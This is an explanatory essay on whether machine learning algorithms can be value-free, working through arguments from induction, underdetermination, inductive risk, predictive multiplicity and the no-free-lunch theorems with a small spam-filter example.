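# Can machine learning algorithms be value-free? The argument from induction

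## What would it mean for a learning algorithm to be value-free?

In machine learning, a branch of computer science, programs derive rules from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. E-mail providers use such programs to catch junk mail, and judges in the United States consult them about the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Many people hope that these programs can be neutral, meaning that nobody's moral, political or commercial aims shape their conclusions. Philosophers of science have debated for decades whether scientists can be neutral in this way, and some have recently applied their arguments to machine learning.

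An inductive inference has a conclusion that goes beyond its premises, so the conclusion can be false even when all the premises are true. Scientists use induction to infer laws from experiments, and learning programs use it to go from past cases to new ones. Several philosophers argue that this alone is enough to bring values into machine learning, however careful the engineers and however clean the data. A 2023 textbook by Prince, quoted in Tom Sterkenburg's *Values in Machine Learning* (2025), already describes machine learning models as "deeply value-laden" because they rely on inductive inference. Sterkenburg himself thinks parts of the argument are too quick.

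### A spam filter and its parts

*Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) introduces the subject with the example of spam filtering. Suppose a user has marked a few thousand old messages as spam or not spam. A program could memorise the spam and throw out any new message that matches one of the old ones, but it would miss spam with new wording. To catch that, the program has to generalise. It might extract the words that point to spam from the marked messages, then check each new message for those words. Computer scientists call this supervised learning, because the examples come with the right answers (the "labels") attached.

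Even a system this small has five parts that are easy to confuse:

- The problem. Someone decided that junk mail was worth filtering, and that the program should answer "spam" or "not spam" and not, say, rank messages by urgency.
- The data, here the marked messages. They come from particular users, who had their own ideas of what counts as junk.
- The learning algorithm, which is the procedure that takes the marked messages and returns a rule. In this case it is a procedure that goes by words and ignores, for instance, the hour at which a message arrived.
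- The trained model, which is the rule that comes out: this list of suspicious words, with this test for applying it.
- The use. The provider may delete whatever the model flags, or only move it to a folder where the user can look it over.

People use "algorithm" for both the learning algorithm and the trained model. Sterkenburg finds this ambiguity in the work of Justin Biddle, a philosopher who has described the value judgements that go into systems for predicting reoffending. Biddle first describes a machine-learning algorithm as something that learns from data, and a few pages later writes that the algorithm is "fixed" once training ends, which is true only of the trained model. The difference matters because engineers make separate decisions about the two. For a message filter, they choose how the learning algorithm generalises from marked messages, and after training they judge whether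 the filter makes few enough mistakes to use.

Some decisions can be counted as part of either the learning algorithm or the problem it is meant to solve. One example is the choice of loss function, the formula that measures how bad each possible error is and whose value training is meant to make small. Sterkenburg counts it as part of the problem, arguing that someone must decide what doing well means before anyone can ask how to get from the data to a rule that does well. Sterkenburg concedes that this separation is hard to maintain in real systems.

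### What the value-free ideal rules out

Elliott and Richards, in *An Introduction to Values and Science*, describe values broadly, as concepts that reflect people's ideals, preferences or goals. The debate depends on the distinction between epistemic and non-epistemic values. An epistemic value is a quality that people prize because they think it helps in reaching truth, such as accuracy or consistency. A non-epistemic value is a moral, social, political or practical aim, such as fairness, safety, profit or convenience. A new version of the spam filter does better by an epistemic value if it labels more messages correctly, and by a non-epistemic value if it also runs on a cheap old phone.

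The value-free ideal is the view that only epistemic values should influence the step from evidence to conclusion. Heather Douglas, one of its best-known critics, remarks in *Values in Science* (2016) that the name is somewhat inaccurate and that "epistemic-values-only-in-scientific-inference" would describe it better.

The value-free ideal allows some values, but only epistemic ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* gives the example of a researcher fitting a curve to data. A complicated curve passes closer to the points than a simple one, so the researcher has to trade accuracy against simplicity. That takes judgement, but defenders of the ideal don't object to it, since accuracy and simplicity are both epistemic values.

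The ideal is also limited to inference, so a scientist who studies cancer to save lives does not breach it, and neither does a company that builds a spam filter to keep its customers. Following Max Weber, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists four points at which values might affect research: the choice of a problem, the gathering of evidence, the acceptance of a hypothesis, and the use of the results. Almost everyone accepts a role for values in the first and last. Douglas even writes that philosophers of science never contested the influence of values on what scientists choose to study. That may be slightly too strong, since Elliott's *Characterizing the Value-Free Ideal* (2025) names Percy Bridgman and Michael Polanyi as thinkers who perhaps held a much stricter ideal than the standard one, in which scientific promise alone should decide the topics of pure research.

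The value-free ideal is appealing because political and commercial interests have interfered with science. In the Soviet Union, the biologist Nikolai Vavilov died in prison because his theories of inheritance conflicted with official ideology, and tobacco companies have paid for research biased in their favor. Douglas traces the present form of the ideal to a dispute that began around 1950, when C. West Churchman and Richard Rudner argued that scientists need ethical values to decide how much evidence is enough. Isaac Levi answered that scientists could use fixed "canons of inference" instead, and in 1977 Thomas Kuhn listed qualities of this sort, including simplicity and scope, and called them values. Philosophers therefore developed the ideal partly in reply to an argument that its critics still use. Elliott and Richards report that most specialists now reject the ideal, while a minority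 defend it or try to revive it in altered form.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also distinguishes what scientists *should* do from what they *can* do. The value-free ideal is a claim about what they should do, and it assumes that they can, at least in principle, gather evidence and accept theories without making moral or political judgements. The arguments from induction concern whether that assumption is true.

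### Three questions in one

Gabbrielle Johnson's *Are Algorithms Value-Free?* (2024) begins with a 2018 survey by the Pew Research Center. Forty per cent of respondents thought computer programs can make decisions free of human bias, and 58 per cent thought programs will always reflect people's biases. The split is hard to interpret because the question can mean at least three things.

"Value-free" can mean that human values don't influence the program at all. Johnson thinks learning algorithms are obviously not value-free in this sense. The argument that they are, because the algorithm is only mathematics and the data are only facts, overlooks that data about a society reflect that society's patterns, including the unjust ones. Even the spam filter starts from a record of what certain people found annoying.

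The question can also be whether engineers make their own design decisions without appeal to values, whatever is in the data. The answer will vary from team to team. One team may honestly do its best with the data it has, while another gives in to pressure for profit. How a given team behaves is an empirical question, and finding that most engineers give in would not settle whether better ones could have resisted.

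Johnson asks whether a value-free algorithm is possible even in principle, or whether values are "constitutive" of the way these programs reach decisions. The argument from induction is meant to settle whether even a superhuman engineer, indifferent to money and unmoved by outside pressure, could build a value-free algorithm. A scandal over prejudiced training data does not show that this engineer must fail. If the argument is sound, however, hiring better engineers or cleaning up the data would not make an algorithm value-free.

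Johnson restricts the question to algorithms that work on real data, replace or assist human decision-makers, and affect other people. This excludes imaginary algorithms that run on made-up data and whose output nobody uses.

### Four ways for a choice to be value-laden

"Value-laden" is ambiguous. Zina Ward (2021), in *On "Value-Laden" Science*, distinguished four ways a value can relate to a choice, and Sterkenburg applies her scheme to machine learning. The scheme fits only if the choices are made by the people who design the algorithm, since it is unclear what it would mean for the algorithm to make value-laden choices of its own.

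A value may be a cause of an engineer's decision even if the engineer never thinks about it. Suppose a company values thrift and has bought its team one small server. The engineer picks the most accurate spam filter that will run on it, which goes by single words and ignores their order. Ward gives a more everyday example in *What does it mean to say that science is value-laden?* A mother who wants to save money cuts the list of shelter dogs to the ten cheapest, and her son, who doesn't know this, picks the cutest. Her frugality helped cause his choice, though it played no part in his reasoning.

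A value may also be something the choice affects. Suppose the filter ignores word order and so marks a job offer that begins with "congratulations" as junk, and the recipient misses the deadline to reply. The choice has harmed something people care about, whatever the engineer intended.

Philosophers of action distinguish motivating reasons, for which a person actually acts, from justifying reasons, which count in favour of the act whether or not anyone acted on them. Suppose the simpler method spares users with old phones a slow and expensive download. That is a good reason to choose it, even if the engineer chose it only to get home early. The justification and the motive are both non-epistemic here, but they are different values.

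If "value-laden" means caused in part by values, the thesis that learning algorithms are value-laden is true but tells us almost nothing. No company takes up spam filtering only to discover truths, and the decision to take it up influences every later decision on the project, so every later decision has a non-epistemic value among its causes. Sterkenburg quotes Ward's remark that all of science is in this way "causally downstream of values". The thesis is no more informative if "value-laden" means having effects on things people value. Johnson's question covers only algorithms that make a difference to people, and for choices whose errors have practical consequences, Ward calls the claim that they affect goods in the world "basically tautological". Elliott similarly concludes that the value-free ideal would probably have to be abandoned if it required scientific judgements to have no effect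 on anything people value.

A payroll program multiplies hours by wages and makes no inferences beyond its data. But someone had it written to save money, and its output determines what people can spend. By either causal standard, it is as value-laden as any learning algorithm, so the claim that learning algorithms are value-laden in these senses cannot be a discovery about induction.

Particular causal claims can still be worth establishing. Ward mentions a 2015 policy of the US National Institutes of Health, which encouraged researchers to collect data on both sexes and report them separately. A concern for equality motivated the policy, and through it affected the work of many scientists who never thought about equality. We learn much more from tracing a specific influence like this than from being told that there is always some influence.

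The remaining sense concerns reasons. From here on, a choice is value-laden when non-epistemic values supply the reasons for it. Reasons can motivate a choice or justify it, and justifying reasons matter more to Johnson's question, because it is easy to imagine an ideal engineer motivated only by curiosity. Ward argues that the argument from inductive risk, the second of the two arguments set out below, makes most sense as the claim that scientists need non-epistemic values to justify certain choices, whatever their motives. Elliott and Richards describe how the two sides talk past each other when nobody makes this distinction explicit. A defender of the value-free ideal insists that scientists can refrain from consciously appealing to moral values, a critic replies that moral values ought to count, and both may be right.

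### Two routes from induction to values

Ward calls arguments of the kind that Johnson brings to machine learning "inevitability arguments". Their conclusion is that values *have* to be involved in a choice, which is a good deal stronger than saying that they often are or that they should be. Two such arguments start from induction. The one that philosophers call the gap argument, or the argument from underdetermination, runs like this when applied to a learning algorithm:

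1. A learning algorithm makes inductive inferences. It returns a trained model that labels cases which were not in the training data.
2. Any body of data is compatible with more than one such model. This is underdetermination, a relative of David Hume's problem of what justifies inferences from the observed to the unobserved.
3. Something other than the data must therefore lead to one model and not another. This is an inductive assumption, or in the phrase that Johnson takes over from Levi, a "canon of inference".
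4. The people who design the algorithm choose its inductive assumptions, and their choice needs a justification.
5. Epistemic values cannot supply the whole justification. They can pull in different directions, and a preference for one of them over its rivals may itself rest on social or political grounds.
6. So non-epistemic values supply part of the justification, and the learning algorithm is value-laden.

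The error argument, or argument from inductive risk, goes back to Churchman and Rudner. Inductive risk is the chance that an inductive conclusion is wrong, together with the harm that follows if it is.

1. The conclusion of an inductive inference can be false even when all the data are correct.
2. Before anyone accepts such a conclusion, or lets a machine act on it, someone must settle how much support is enough.
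3. How much is enough depends on how bad a mistake would be.
4. How bad a mistake would be is a moral or practical question.
5. So the decision to accept an inductive conclusion needs non-epistemic values to justify it.

Johnson illustrates the error argument with a program that distinguishes human shapes from other shapes. An accuracy of 75 per cent is annoying but tolerable if the program switches on the lights in an office building, but people should demand near-perfect accuracy if it stops a self-driving car from hitting pedestrians. The two uses differ only in how much harm a mistake does, since the task is the same and presumably the images are too.

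Philosophers disagree about how the two arguments are related, and some treat the error argument as a special case of the gap argument. In machine learning, though, they apply most naturally to different parts of the system. The gap argument concerns the learning algorithm, where somebody has to choose how to generalise, and the error argument mainly concerns the decision that the trained model is good enough to use. Johnson explains inference as "the point at which we decide to accept or reject some conclusion", which suggests the trained model, while Sterkenburg focuses on the learning step. An engineer could have an excellent epistemic reason for the way the spam filter generalises and still have to decide how many lost job offers to tolerate.

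## Why can data alone not settle what a learner should conclude?

The gap argument and the error argument both start from the fact that induction goes beyond its premises, but they rely on different consequences of that fact. Johnson distinguishes two ways induction differs from deduction. The error argument rests on the fact that induction can lead from true premises to a false conclusion.

The gap argument rests on a difference between how deductive and inductive inferences are justified. We can see that "all crows are black" and "this bird is a crow" imply "this bird is black" without examining the world. But whether a thousand black crows are evidence about the next crow depends on what the world is like. If each crow's colour were unrelated to the others', seeing a thousand black ones would not help us predict the colour of the next.

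David Hume's problem of induction is the question of why past sunrises should support, to any degree, the prediction that the sun will rise tomorrow. Johnson regards it as a common mistake to reduce this problem to a lack of certainty. Andrews (2025) presents it that way in *The Immortal Science of ML*, explaining that however often we have seen the sun rise, we can't be certain that it will rise tomorrow.

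### Hume's problem and Goodman's riddle

We could justify inferring unobserved cases from observed ones if we knew that nature is uniform, so that the two resemble each other. In the eighteenth century, Hume asked how anyone could know this. Logic alone can't prove it, because we can imagine without contradiction that the course of nature changes tomorrow. Experience can't prove it either. Arguing that nature will stay uniform because it has been so far is circular, like trusting a fortune teller because she predicted that her predictions would come true. The argument infers the unobserved from the observed, which is the kind of inference that needed a justification.

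Hume thought that people practise induction by natural instinct and will go on doing so, and he did not recommend giving it up. He argued that they all rely on a principle they cannot justify without assuming it.

In 1955 the American philosopher Nelson Goodman showed that the principle would not help much even if we could assume it without argument. He invented the word "grue", which is defined using a chosen date, say 1 January 2030. A thing is grue if someone examines it before that date and it is green, or if nobody examines it before that date and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. If emeralds are uniform in being green, the first new emerald someone examines in 2030 will be green. If they are uniform in being grue, it will be blue. The evidence and the form of reasoning are the same in both cases, but the predictions contradict each other.

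Which words look artificial depends on the words one starts with. Goodman used this point to answer the objection that "grue" is artificial because its definition includes a date. He defined a partner, "bleen", for things that are blue if examined before the date and green otherwise. People who had grown up with "grue" and "bleen" would need a date to define "green", as grue if examined before 2030 and bleen otherwise. Goodman accepted that we should expect green emeralds, but argued that neither the list of emeralds nor the form of the inference explains why.

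Johnson accordingly describes the principle that nature is uniform as "trivially true". The future will always resemble the past in some respect, but what a learner should conclude depends on which. Ratti, in *Machine Learning and the Ethics of Induction*, sees two kinds of assumption in machine learning. A general assumption of uniformity makes it sensible to learn from past cases at all, and narrower assumptions limit which patterns the learner may extend to new cases.

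### Eight kinds of message and 256 rules

A very small spam filter shows how much the narrower assumptions matter. Suppose it uses only three yes/no features: whether a message mentions a prize, whether the sender is unknown, and whether the message contains a link. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 kinds of message. A labelling rule labels each kind as spam or not spam, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. The user has labelled messages of five of these kinds.

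| Prize | Unknown sender | Link | User's label | Rule A: spam if it mentions a prize | Rule B: spam only if it matches known spam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | not spam | not spam | not spam |
| no | no | yes | not spam | not spam | not spam |
| no | yes | no | not spam | not spam | not spam |
| yes | no | no | spam | spam | spam |
| yes | yes | no | spam | spam | spam |
| no | yes | yes | none yet | not spam | not spam |
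| yes | no | yes | none yet | spam | not spam |
| yes | yes | yes | none yet | spam | not spam |

Each label halves the number of rules that fit, so five labels reduce it from 256 to 8. These eight rules cover every possible way of labelling the three unmarked kinds of message. For each unmarked kind, four rules classify it as "spam" and four as "not spam", so the data do not favour either answer. A sixth label would leave four rules, again evenly split on each of the two remaining kinds. A single rule remains only when the user has marked all eight kinds, and by then the filter has nothing left to predict. Real filters are in a worse position, because thirty yes/no features already allow more than a billion kinds of message.

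Suppose the engineer assumes that at most one feature matters. Only eight of the 256 rules satisfy this: three that call a message spam when a certain feature is present, three that do so when it is absent, and two that treat all messages alike. Of these, only rule A fits the five labels. The filter can now classify every message, but the five labels don't show that the assumption holds for the other three kinds of message. Perhaps the user would want a message from the school raffle organiser that mentions a prize and includes a link.

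A program that memorises old spam and throws out only what matches it is following rule B, one of the eight surviving rules. The program makes an assumption even though it seems not to, because it treats every unfamiliar kind of message as harmless without the user having said so.

The data can rule out some assumptions. Suppose the engineer had guessed that only the *number* of features matters. A message with only a prize is spam, while a message with only an unknown sender is not. Each has one feature, so no rule based on the number alone fits the data. But the data give no basis for choosing among the assumptions that are consistent with them.

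*The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* (1980), by the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, argues that a learner needs a bias to generalise. Mitchell used "bias" to mean any basis for preferring one generalisation to another, apart from "strict consistency with the instances". A learner without a bias would consider every possible rule and reject only those that contradict an example. For any surviving rule and any new case, another rule fits the examples equally well but gives the opposite answer on that case and the same answer everywhere else. The surviving rules therefore split evenly on every new case, and the learner can classify only what it has already seen. Computer scientists now call such a preference an "inductive bias", a term that implies no moral judgement. A preference for rules that use only one feature is an example. The no-free-lunch theorems extend this kind of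 counting to the average performance of learning algorithms.

Keeping all the rules and weighing them by probability, as Bayesian statisticians do, doesn't help. With equal weights, the eight surviving rules still give each unmarked kind of message an even chance of being spam. Unequal weights break the tie, but then the weights are the inductive bias. Picking the rule with the fewest errors doesn't help either. Gilbert Harman and Sanjeev Kulkarni, whom Ratti follows here, point out that many rules will tie unless someone first restricts the candidates. For example, an engineer who wants to tell French bulldogs from Boston terriers might consider only rules with one cut-off for height and one for weight.

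None of this yet involves moral or political values. "At most one feature matters" is a factual claim about messages. The counting supports the early steps of the gap argument, up to the claim that every learner needs inductive assumptions, but it doesn't establish what could justify them. Mitchell thought that good biases could come from knowledge of the subject or a preference for simple rules, but he also mentioned the intended use of the result. He wrote that if a false alarm does much more harm than a miss, the learner should prefer narrower rules. The harm of errors would then influence how the learner generalises.

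### When equally accurate models disagree

In practice, too, data often don't settle which model to choose. Engineers start from much stronger assumptions than the small example does, where most of the 256 rules are silly, and they have far more data. But in 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman described problems in which quite different models fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which several people give credible but incompatible accounts of the same crime.

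Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, measured how many people's predictions depend on which of several similarly accurate classifiers is used. They used eight data sets about people in the American justice system, each covering between 5,380 and 114,522 people and recording, for example, whether a person was later rearrested. They considered only linear classifiers, which add up points for features such as age and earlier convictions and compare the total with a cut-off. For each data set, they found the most accurate linear classifier, then counted the people who would get a different prediction from at least one rival that was at most one percentage point less accurate. The share was between 4 and 53 per cent, depending on the data set. In data on people scored by COMPAS, a commercial risk-assessment tool, it was 44 per cent, and replacing the best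 classifier with a single rival could change 17 per cent of all predictions.

The 44 per cent is a worst-case figure because it includes people about whom only one rival disagrees with the rest. Yes-or-no answers also exaggerate some differences, because a slight change in the model reverses the prediction for a person whose score is close to the cut-off. When Marx and colleagues instead built 1,100 rivals by varying the settings of a standard method, only 10 per cent of people received conflicting predictions. But they warn that such a limited search cannot prove that there are no conflicts.

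The error rates of two models limit how often they can disagree. On a yes-or-no question, at least one of them must be wrong wherever they differ. So if the best model is wrong in a fraction *R* of cases and its rival in at most *R* + *ε*, they can disagree in at most 2*R* + *ε*, which is much lower for accurate models than for inaccurate ones. The best linear model for the COMPAS data misclassified 32.7 per cent of the people used to fit it, so a rival with an error rate up to one percentage point higher could disagree with it about as many as 66.4 per cent of them.

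Emily Black, Manish Raghavan and Solon Barocas drew hope from such findings in 2022, because a company with many equally accurate models could choose a fairer or simpler one without losing accuracy. They also worried about what they call a "crisis of justifiability". As *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) explains it, a person refused a loan by one model may fairly object if an equally accurate model would have approved it. Adding a moral value such as fairness to the data and epistemic values may narrow the choice of model without settling it. When Marx and colleagues tried to choose between models for the COMPAS data by minimising the difference in accuracy between African Americans and other groups, 102 models were still within one percentage point of the best on that measure too.

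Models can also make nearly the same predictions on familiar cases but very different ones on unfamiliar cases. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on test data from the same source as the training data. Their simplest example is an epidemic forecast that depends on *β*, the rate at which an infected person infects others, and *D*, the number of days a person stays infectious. Early on, when almost everyone can still catch the disease, infections grow at the rate *β* − 1/*D*, so the case counts can be used to estimate this difference but not *β* and *D* separately. A disease with *β* = 0.5 and *D* = 4 grows at 0.25 a day, and so does one with *β* = 0.35 and *D* = 10. Yet by the standard equations,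 about 15 per cent of the population are infected at the peak of the first epidemic and about 36 per cent at the peak of the second. D'Amour and colleagues show two forecasts that match the early data equally well but have peaks that differ by orders of magnitude. The program returned one or the other depending on the value of *D* at which it happened to start its search.

The same thing happens in large neural networks. D'Amour and colleagues trained fifty copies of one image classifier that differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made in training. The copies were almost equally accurate on ordinary test photographs, averaging 75.9 per cent with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated photographs, their average accuracy fell to 19.7 per cent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary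 photographs poorly predicted its accuracy on pixelated ones. In a separate test with photographs of objects in unusual settings, two copies gave different answers for about 51 per cent of the images on average, compared with about 25 per cent for ordinary photographs of the same kinds of object.

One experiment by D'Amour and colleagues comes close to the question of values. They trained a hundred versions of the language model BERT, again differing only in their random seeds, to rate how similar two sentences are. All of them matched human ratings about equally well. The researchers then checked whether each model rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking", repeated this for many professions, and compared the results with the share of women in each profession. The correlation was about 0.3 for some models and 0.7 for others, so some relied on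 gender much more than others.

People pick random seeds arbitrarily, without a moral reason, so chance can fill the gap that the data leave. The gap alone therefore doesn't show that anyone's values filled it. But if the gender test shows an engineer that equally accurate models differ in how far they rely on stereotypes, the engineer needs a reason other than accuracy to choose between them.

### Recent measurements

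Newer methods still have this problem. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, trained 1,500 neural networks to read medical images. They trained fifty copies for each combination of image type and network design, varying only the random starting values of the last layer. In the main experiments, statistical tests distinguished only two of the networks from the best in their group. Yet the share of images on which the fifty copies did not all agree ranged from 1.2 per cent for one design on blood cells to 50 per cent for another on breast ultrasounds.

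Some of these networks may not be equally valid. In one group, measured accuracy varied by up to 16 percentage points, though the tests could not rule out chance as the cause. With more test images, researchers might have been able to discard some of the copies. Lockfisch and colleagues also found that copies of more accurate models agreed more often. A larger network raised accuracy on breast ultrasounds from 84.7 to 89.1 per cent, and the share of images on which all copies agreed rose by 12.8 percentage points. For chest X-rays, where the larger network was no more accurate, agreement hardly changed.

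A small number of models often reveals most of the conflict between predictions. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, trained 500 decision trees on a version of the COMPAS data and found conflicting predictions for 48 per cent of people. A complete list of more than two million near-best trees raised the figure only to 52 per cent. These figures are not directly comparable with Marx and colleagues' 44 per cent, because the models were of a different type.

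However, even when there are many good models, they do not always disagree severely. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, studied 17,542 releases from prisons in Catalonia, where officials have used a risk-assessment tool since 2009. They built many models with similar accuracy and similar error rates across groups, and found that the models agreed far more often than a worst-case calculation guarantees. Where the models disagree, Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest risk level that any of them assigns. That may be a good policy, but justifying it requires a view about how the state should treat people in cases of doubt, which the data cannot provide.

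Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) reached a related conclusion in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* by varying one source of randomness at a time in pools of 100 networks. Random starting values often produced fewer near-best networks than a random order of the training data did, but those networks disagreed more. The number of good models therefore does not reliably indicate how much they conflict. Networks that gave the same answer also sometimes relied on different features, a form of what Black, Raghavan and Barocas call procedural multiplicity. *Temporal Predictive Multiplicity* (2026) extends the problem to forecasting, describing equally accurate models that predict different paths over time.

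These figures all depend on what "equally good" means. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) reports that the amount of disagreement between models varies considerably with the measure of performance. Models that are near the best at ranking people by risk may disagree with each other more, or less, than models whose probabilities are near the best at matching actual frequencies.

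### Too little data, or outcomes that the features do not fix

More data would settle some of these disagreements but not others. A learner can make errors because it has seen too few cases, as the small spam filter does when it guesses about the three unmarked kinds of message. It can also make errors because the features it uses do not determine the outcome. Suppose the user has now marked two hundred messages that mention a prize, come from an unknown sender and contain a link, and that 60 per cent of them were spam. The filter uses only these three features, so it must give all two hundred the same answer and can be right about at most 60 per cent of them. Another thousand messages of this kind would give a more precise estimate of the percentage, but the filter still could not tell which ones the user wants to read.

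Frohnapfel and colleagues built an artificial data set in which half of the points lay in regions that each contained only one label. The other half lay in a region where the two labels were equally common and thoroughly mixed, so no rule could be expected to beat a coin toss there. Even a perfect learner would be right only about 75 per cent of the time on average. When the researchers trained 10,000 models, each on fresh data, the models agreed in the clear regions and split almost evenly in the mixed one. When they trained all 10,000 on the same 8,000 points, the models often agreed in the mixed region too. Agreement among models can therefore come from shared data, and it does not prove that the features determine the label.

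Errors of this kind are permanent only while the features stay the same. If the spam filter had a feature recording whether the user had ever replied to the sender, it might separate most of the wanted messages from the rest. For predictions about people's lives, there may be no such feature. Whether a released prisoner is convicted again can depend on a job offer or a quarrel that happens long after the prediction. Such noise also makes it harder to choose between models. Earlier work that Apicella and colleagues cite found that noisier data tend to enlarge the set of near-best models.

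More data helps only if it bears on the question. A million more ordinary photographs might not show which of D'Amour and colleagues' networks performs best on pixelated images, while a few thousand pixelated photographs could. No amount of data will fix a filter that can use only one feature if the user's decisions depend on two.

The distinction matters for the two arguments from induction. The gap argument applies most directly where data are scarce, because what the learner concludes then depends more on inductive assumptions. Where the features do not fix the outcome, even a learner with exact frequencies would be wrong about many individual cases. Someone would still have to decide whether a 60 per cent chance of spam is enough to delete a message, which is the kind of decision the error argument is about.

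### Norton's local facts

Hume and Goodman both asked about principles that would cover every induction. The philosopher of science John Norton thinks there are none. In *Author's responses* (2021), he defends what he calls the material theory of induction, according to which each inductive inference is justified by facts about its own subject matter.

His favourite example is Marie Curie's work on radium. Curie had only a few tiny samples of radium chloride, but she inferred that all radium chloride forms crystals like those of barium chloride. The inference has the form "some F's are G, so all F's are G", which usually fails. Her samples were also in Paris, at a certain temperature, and prepared by her, but nobody would infer that all radium chloride shares those properties. Her inference about the crystals was good because mineralogists had spent more than a century finding out which properties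 of crystals generalise, and had learned that a chemical substance generally has a characteristic crystal form. Some risk remained, because a few substances crystallise in more than one way.

Norton argues that the green emeralds example, too, looks convincing only because background facts guided the choice of "emerald" and "green". If the background fact behind an inference is false, the inference is a fallacy, however natural it seemed. In 1871 the physicist George Stoney explained the separate lines in the light of hydrogen by comparing the gas to a vibrating violin string. The lines actually come from quantum jumps in the atom, so on Norton's theory Stoney's analogy never supported his conclusion. An inference can also be good even if the person making it could not say which fact justifies it.

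Norton's theory fits how engineers and scientists often close the gap. Epidemiologists can study patients to find out how long people stay infectious, so they do not have to guess *D* from early case counts. Andrews describes a similar step in AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. The program uses data on related proteins, in which a change at one place in the chain often goes with a change at a distant place. The two places may touch when the protein folds, and this fact about proteins justifies favoring some shapes over others.

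If Norton is right, the first question about an inductive assumption is whether it is true of the subject at hand. One would need to ask only whether facts about spam favour a simple rule for spam, not whether simplicity is a virtue in general. Johnson reports that Norton even warns against calling such criteria "values" or "virtues", because the words suggest that scientists may choose the criteria freely. Norton's view would make the later steps of the gap argument harder to defend.

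Some philosophers think Norton gives up general rules too quickly. Alan Baker suggests treating a rule such as "all observed F's have been G, so the next F will be G" as a default that scientists may use until they find a reason not to. Norton replies that a default should be right most of the time, and that this one fails for nearly every F and G. A harder problem is that people learned the background facts by induction too, so those inferences needed further background facts. Johnson, who finds Norton's case compelling, grants that its answer to Hume is controversial. Norton has removed the single principle that had to justify itself, but a critic can still ask where the chain of facts begins.

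In machine learning, the known facts may also be too weak to settle the choice. Curie knew from mineralogy which property to generalise. An engineer may know from criminology that age and earlier convictions matter, but still have no grounds for choosing among a hundred near-best models that weigh them differently. When those models disagree about a particular prisoner, Norton's theory does not justify preferring either prediction, and the engineer must look for more facts or find some other reason to choose.

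## Do the no-free-lunch theorems show that learning needs values?

In the 1990s the physicist and computer scientist David Wolpert proved several theorems that seem to show that no learning algorithm is better than the rest on every subject. If so, an engineer who has run out of facts about spam or prisoners can't simply use the best algorithm overall. Computer scientists call these the no-free-lunch theorems, because an algorithm's success on some problems is offset by failure on others. The philosopher Ravit Dotan has used one of them to argue that non-epistemic values are essential to choosing between theories, in any science and for any reasoner.

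### Why every guesser gets 1.5 right

In the small spam filter, the eight rules that fit the user's labels differ only on the three unmarked kinds of message. Any of the eight could be the correct one for this user. For each possibility, the table shows how many of the three kinds rule A (spam if it mentions a prize) and rule B (spam only if it matches known spam) would get right.

| Unknown sender and link | Prize and link | All three features | Rule A: number right | Rule B: number right |
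|---|---|---|---|---|
| not spam | not spam | not spam | 1 | 3 |
| not spam | not spam | spam | 2 | 2 |
| not spam | spam | not spam | 2 | 2 |
| not spam | spam | spam | 3 | 1 |
| spam | not spam | not spam | 0 | 2 |
| spam | not spam | spam | 1 | 1 |
| spam | spam | not spam | 1 | 1 |
| spam | spam | spam | 2 | 0 |
| | | **Average** | **1.5** | **1.5** |

The averages match because, for each unmarked kind, half of the rows give one label and half give the other. Any guess about that kind is therefore right in half of the rows, and three kinds give an average of 3 × ½ = 1.5 correct guesses. A coin toss has the same average, and so does a filter that always contradicts rule A. Any other five labels would give the same result, since they would also leave eight rules that split evenly.

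Wolpert's 1996 theorem extends this count to any finite number of inputs and to labels that depend partly on chance. As Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) explain in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, the theorem gives equal weight to every possible connection between features and labels. Every learning algorithm then has the same expected error on cases outside its training data, and for yes-or-no labels that error is ½.

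The theorem counts only predictions about new kinds of case, whereas most of learning theory also counts predictions about familiar ones. In its usual form, the theorem also treats all mistakes as equally bad. If losing a wanted message is instead ten times as bad as receiving spam, a filter that calls all three unmarked kinds "not spam" has an average loss of 3 × ½ × 1 = 1.5, while one that calls them all "spam" has an average loss of 3 × ½ × 10 = 15.

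Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, compares two ways of choosing between learning algorithms. Engineers often use cross-validation, which means holding back part of the data, training each algorithm on the rest, and keeping the one that makes the fewest errors on the part held back. "Anti-cross-validation" follows the same procedure but keeps the algorithm with the most errors. With equal weights, it does as well on new cases as cross-validation. Yet testing a theory on fresh data is close to what people mean by the scientific method, and Wolpert finds it hard to imagine a scientist who would prefer anti-cross-validation.

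Wolpert believes that some algorithms work better than others in practice because they are better "aligned" with the problems people actually give them. For example, researchers have spent thousands of person-years on algorithms for finding short routes through many cities, and have presumably ended up with ones that suit the routes people care about. Wolpert uses the equal weights as a mathematical tool for comparing algorithms, and does not recommend believing in them.

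### A weaker theorem without averages

Some versions of the theorem need no weights. Sterkenburg and Grünwald say the versions have in common the claim that, for any algorithm that goes from data alone to a conclusion, there is a situation in which it does badly and another such algorithm does well. In the fifth row of the table, for example, rule A gets nothing right, but a filter that happened to guess that row would get all three kinds right.

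The no-free-lunch proof in Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's textbook averages over labellings without assuming anything about how likely each one is. Suppose a learner sees at most half of the possible kinds of case, and all kinds are equally common. Averaged over every possible way of labelling the kinds, it errs on half of those it hasn't seen, so its overall error averages at least ½ × ½ = ¼. The errors can't all be below their average, so for at least one labelling the learner's expected error is ¼ or more, although an algorithm that always returned the correct rule for that labelling would make no errors.

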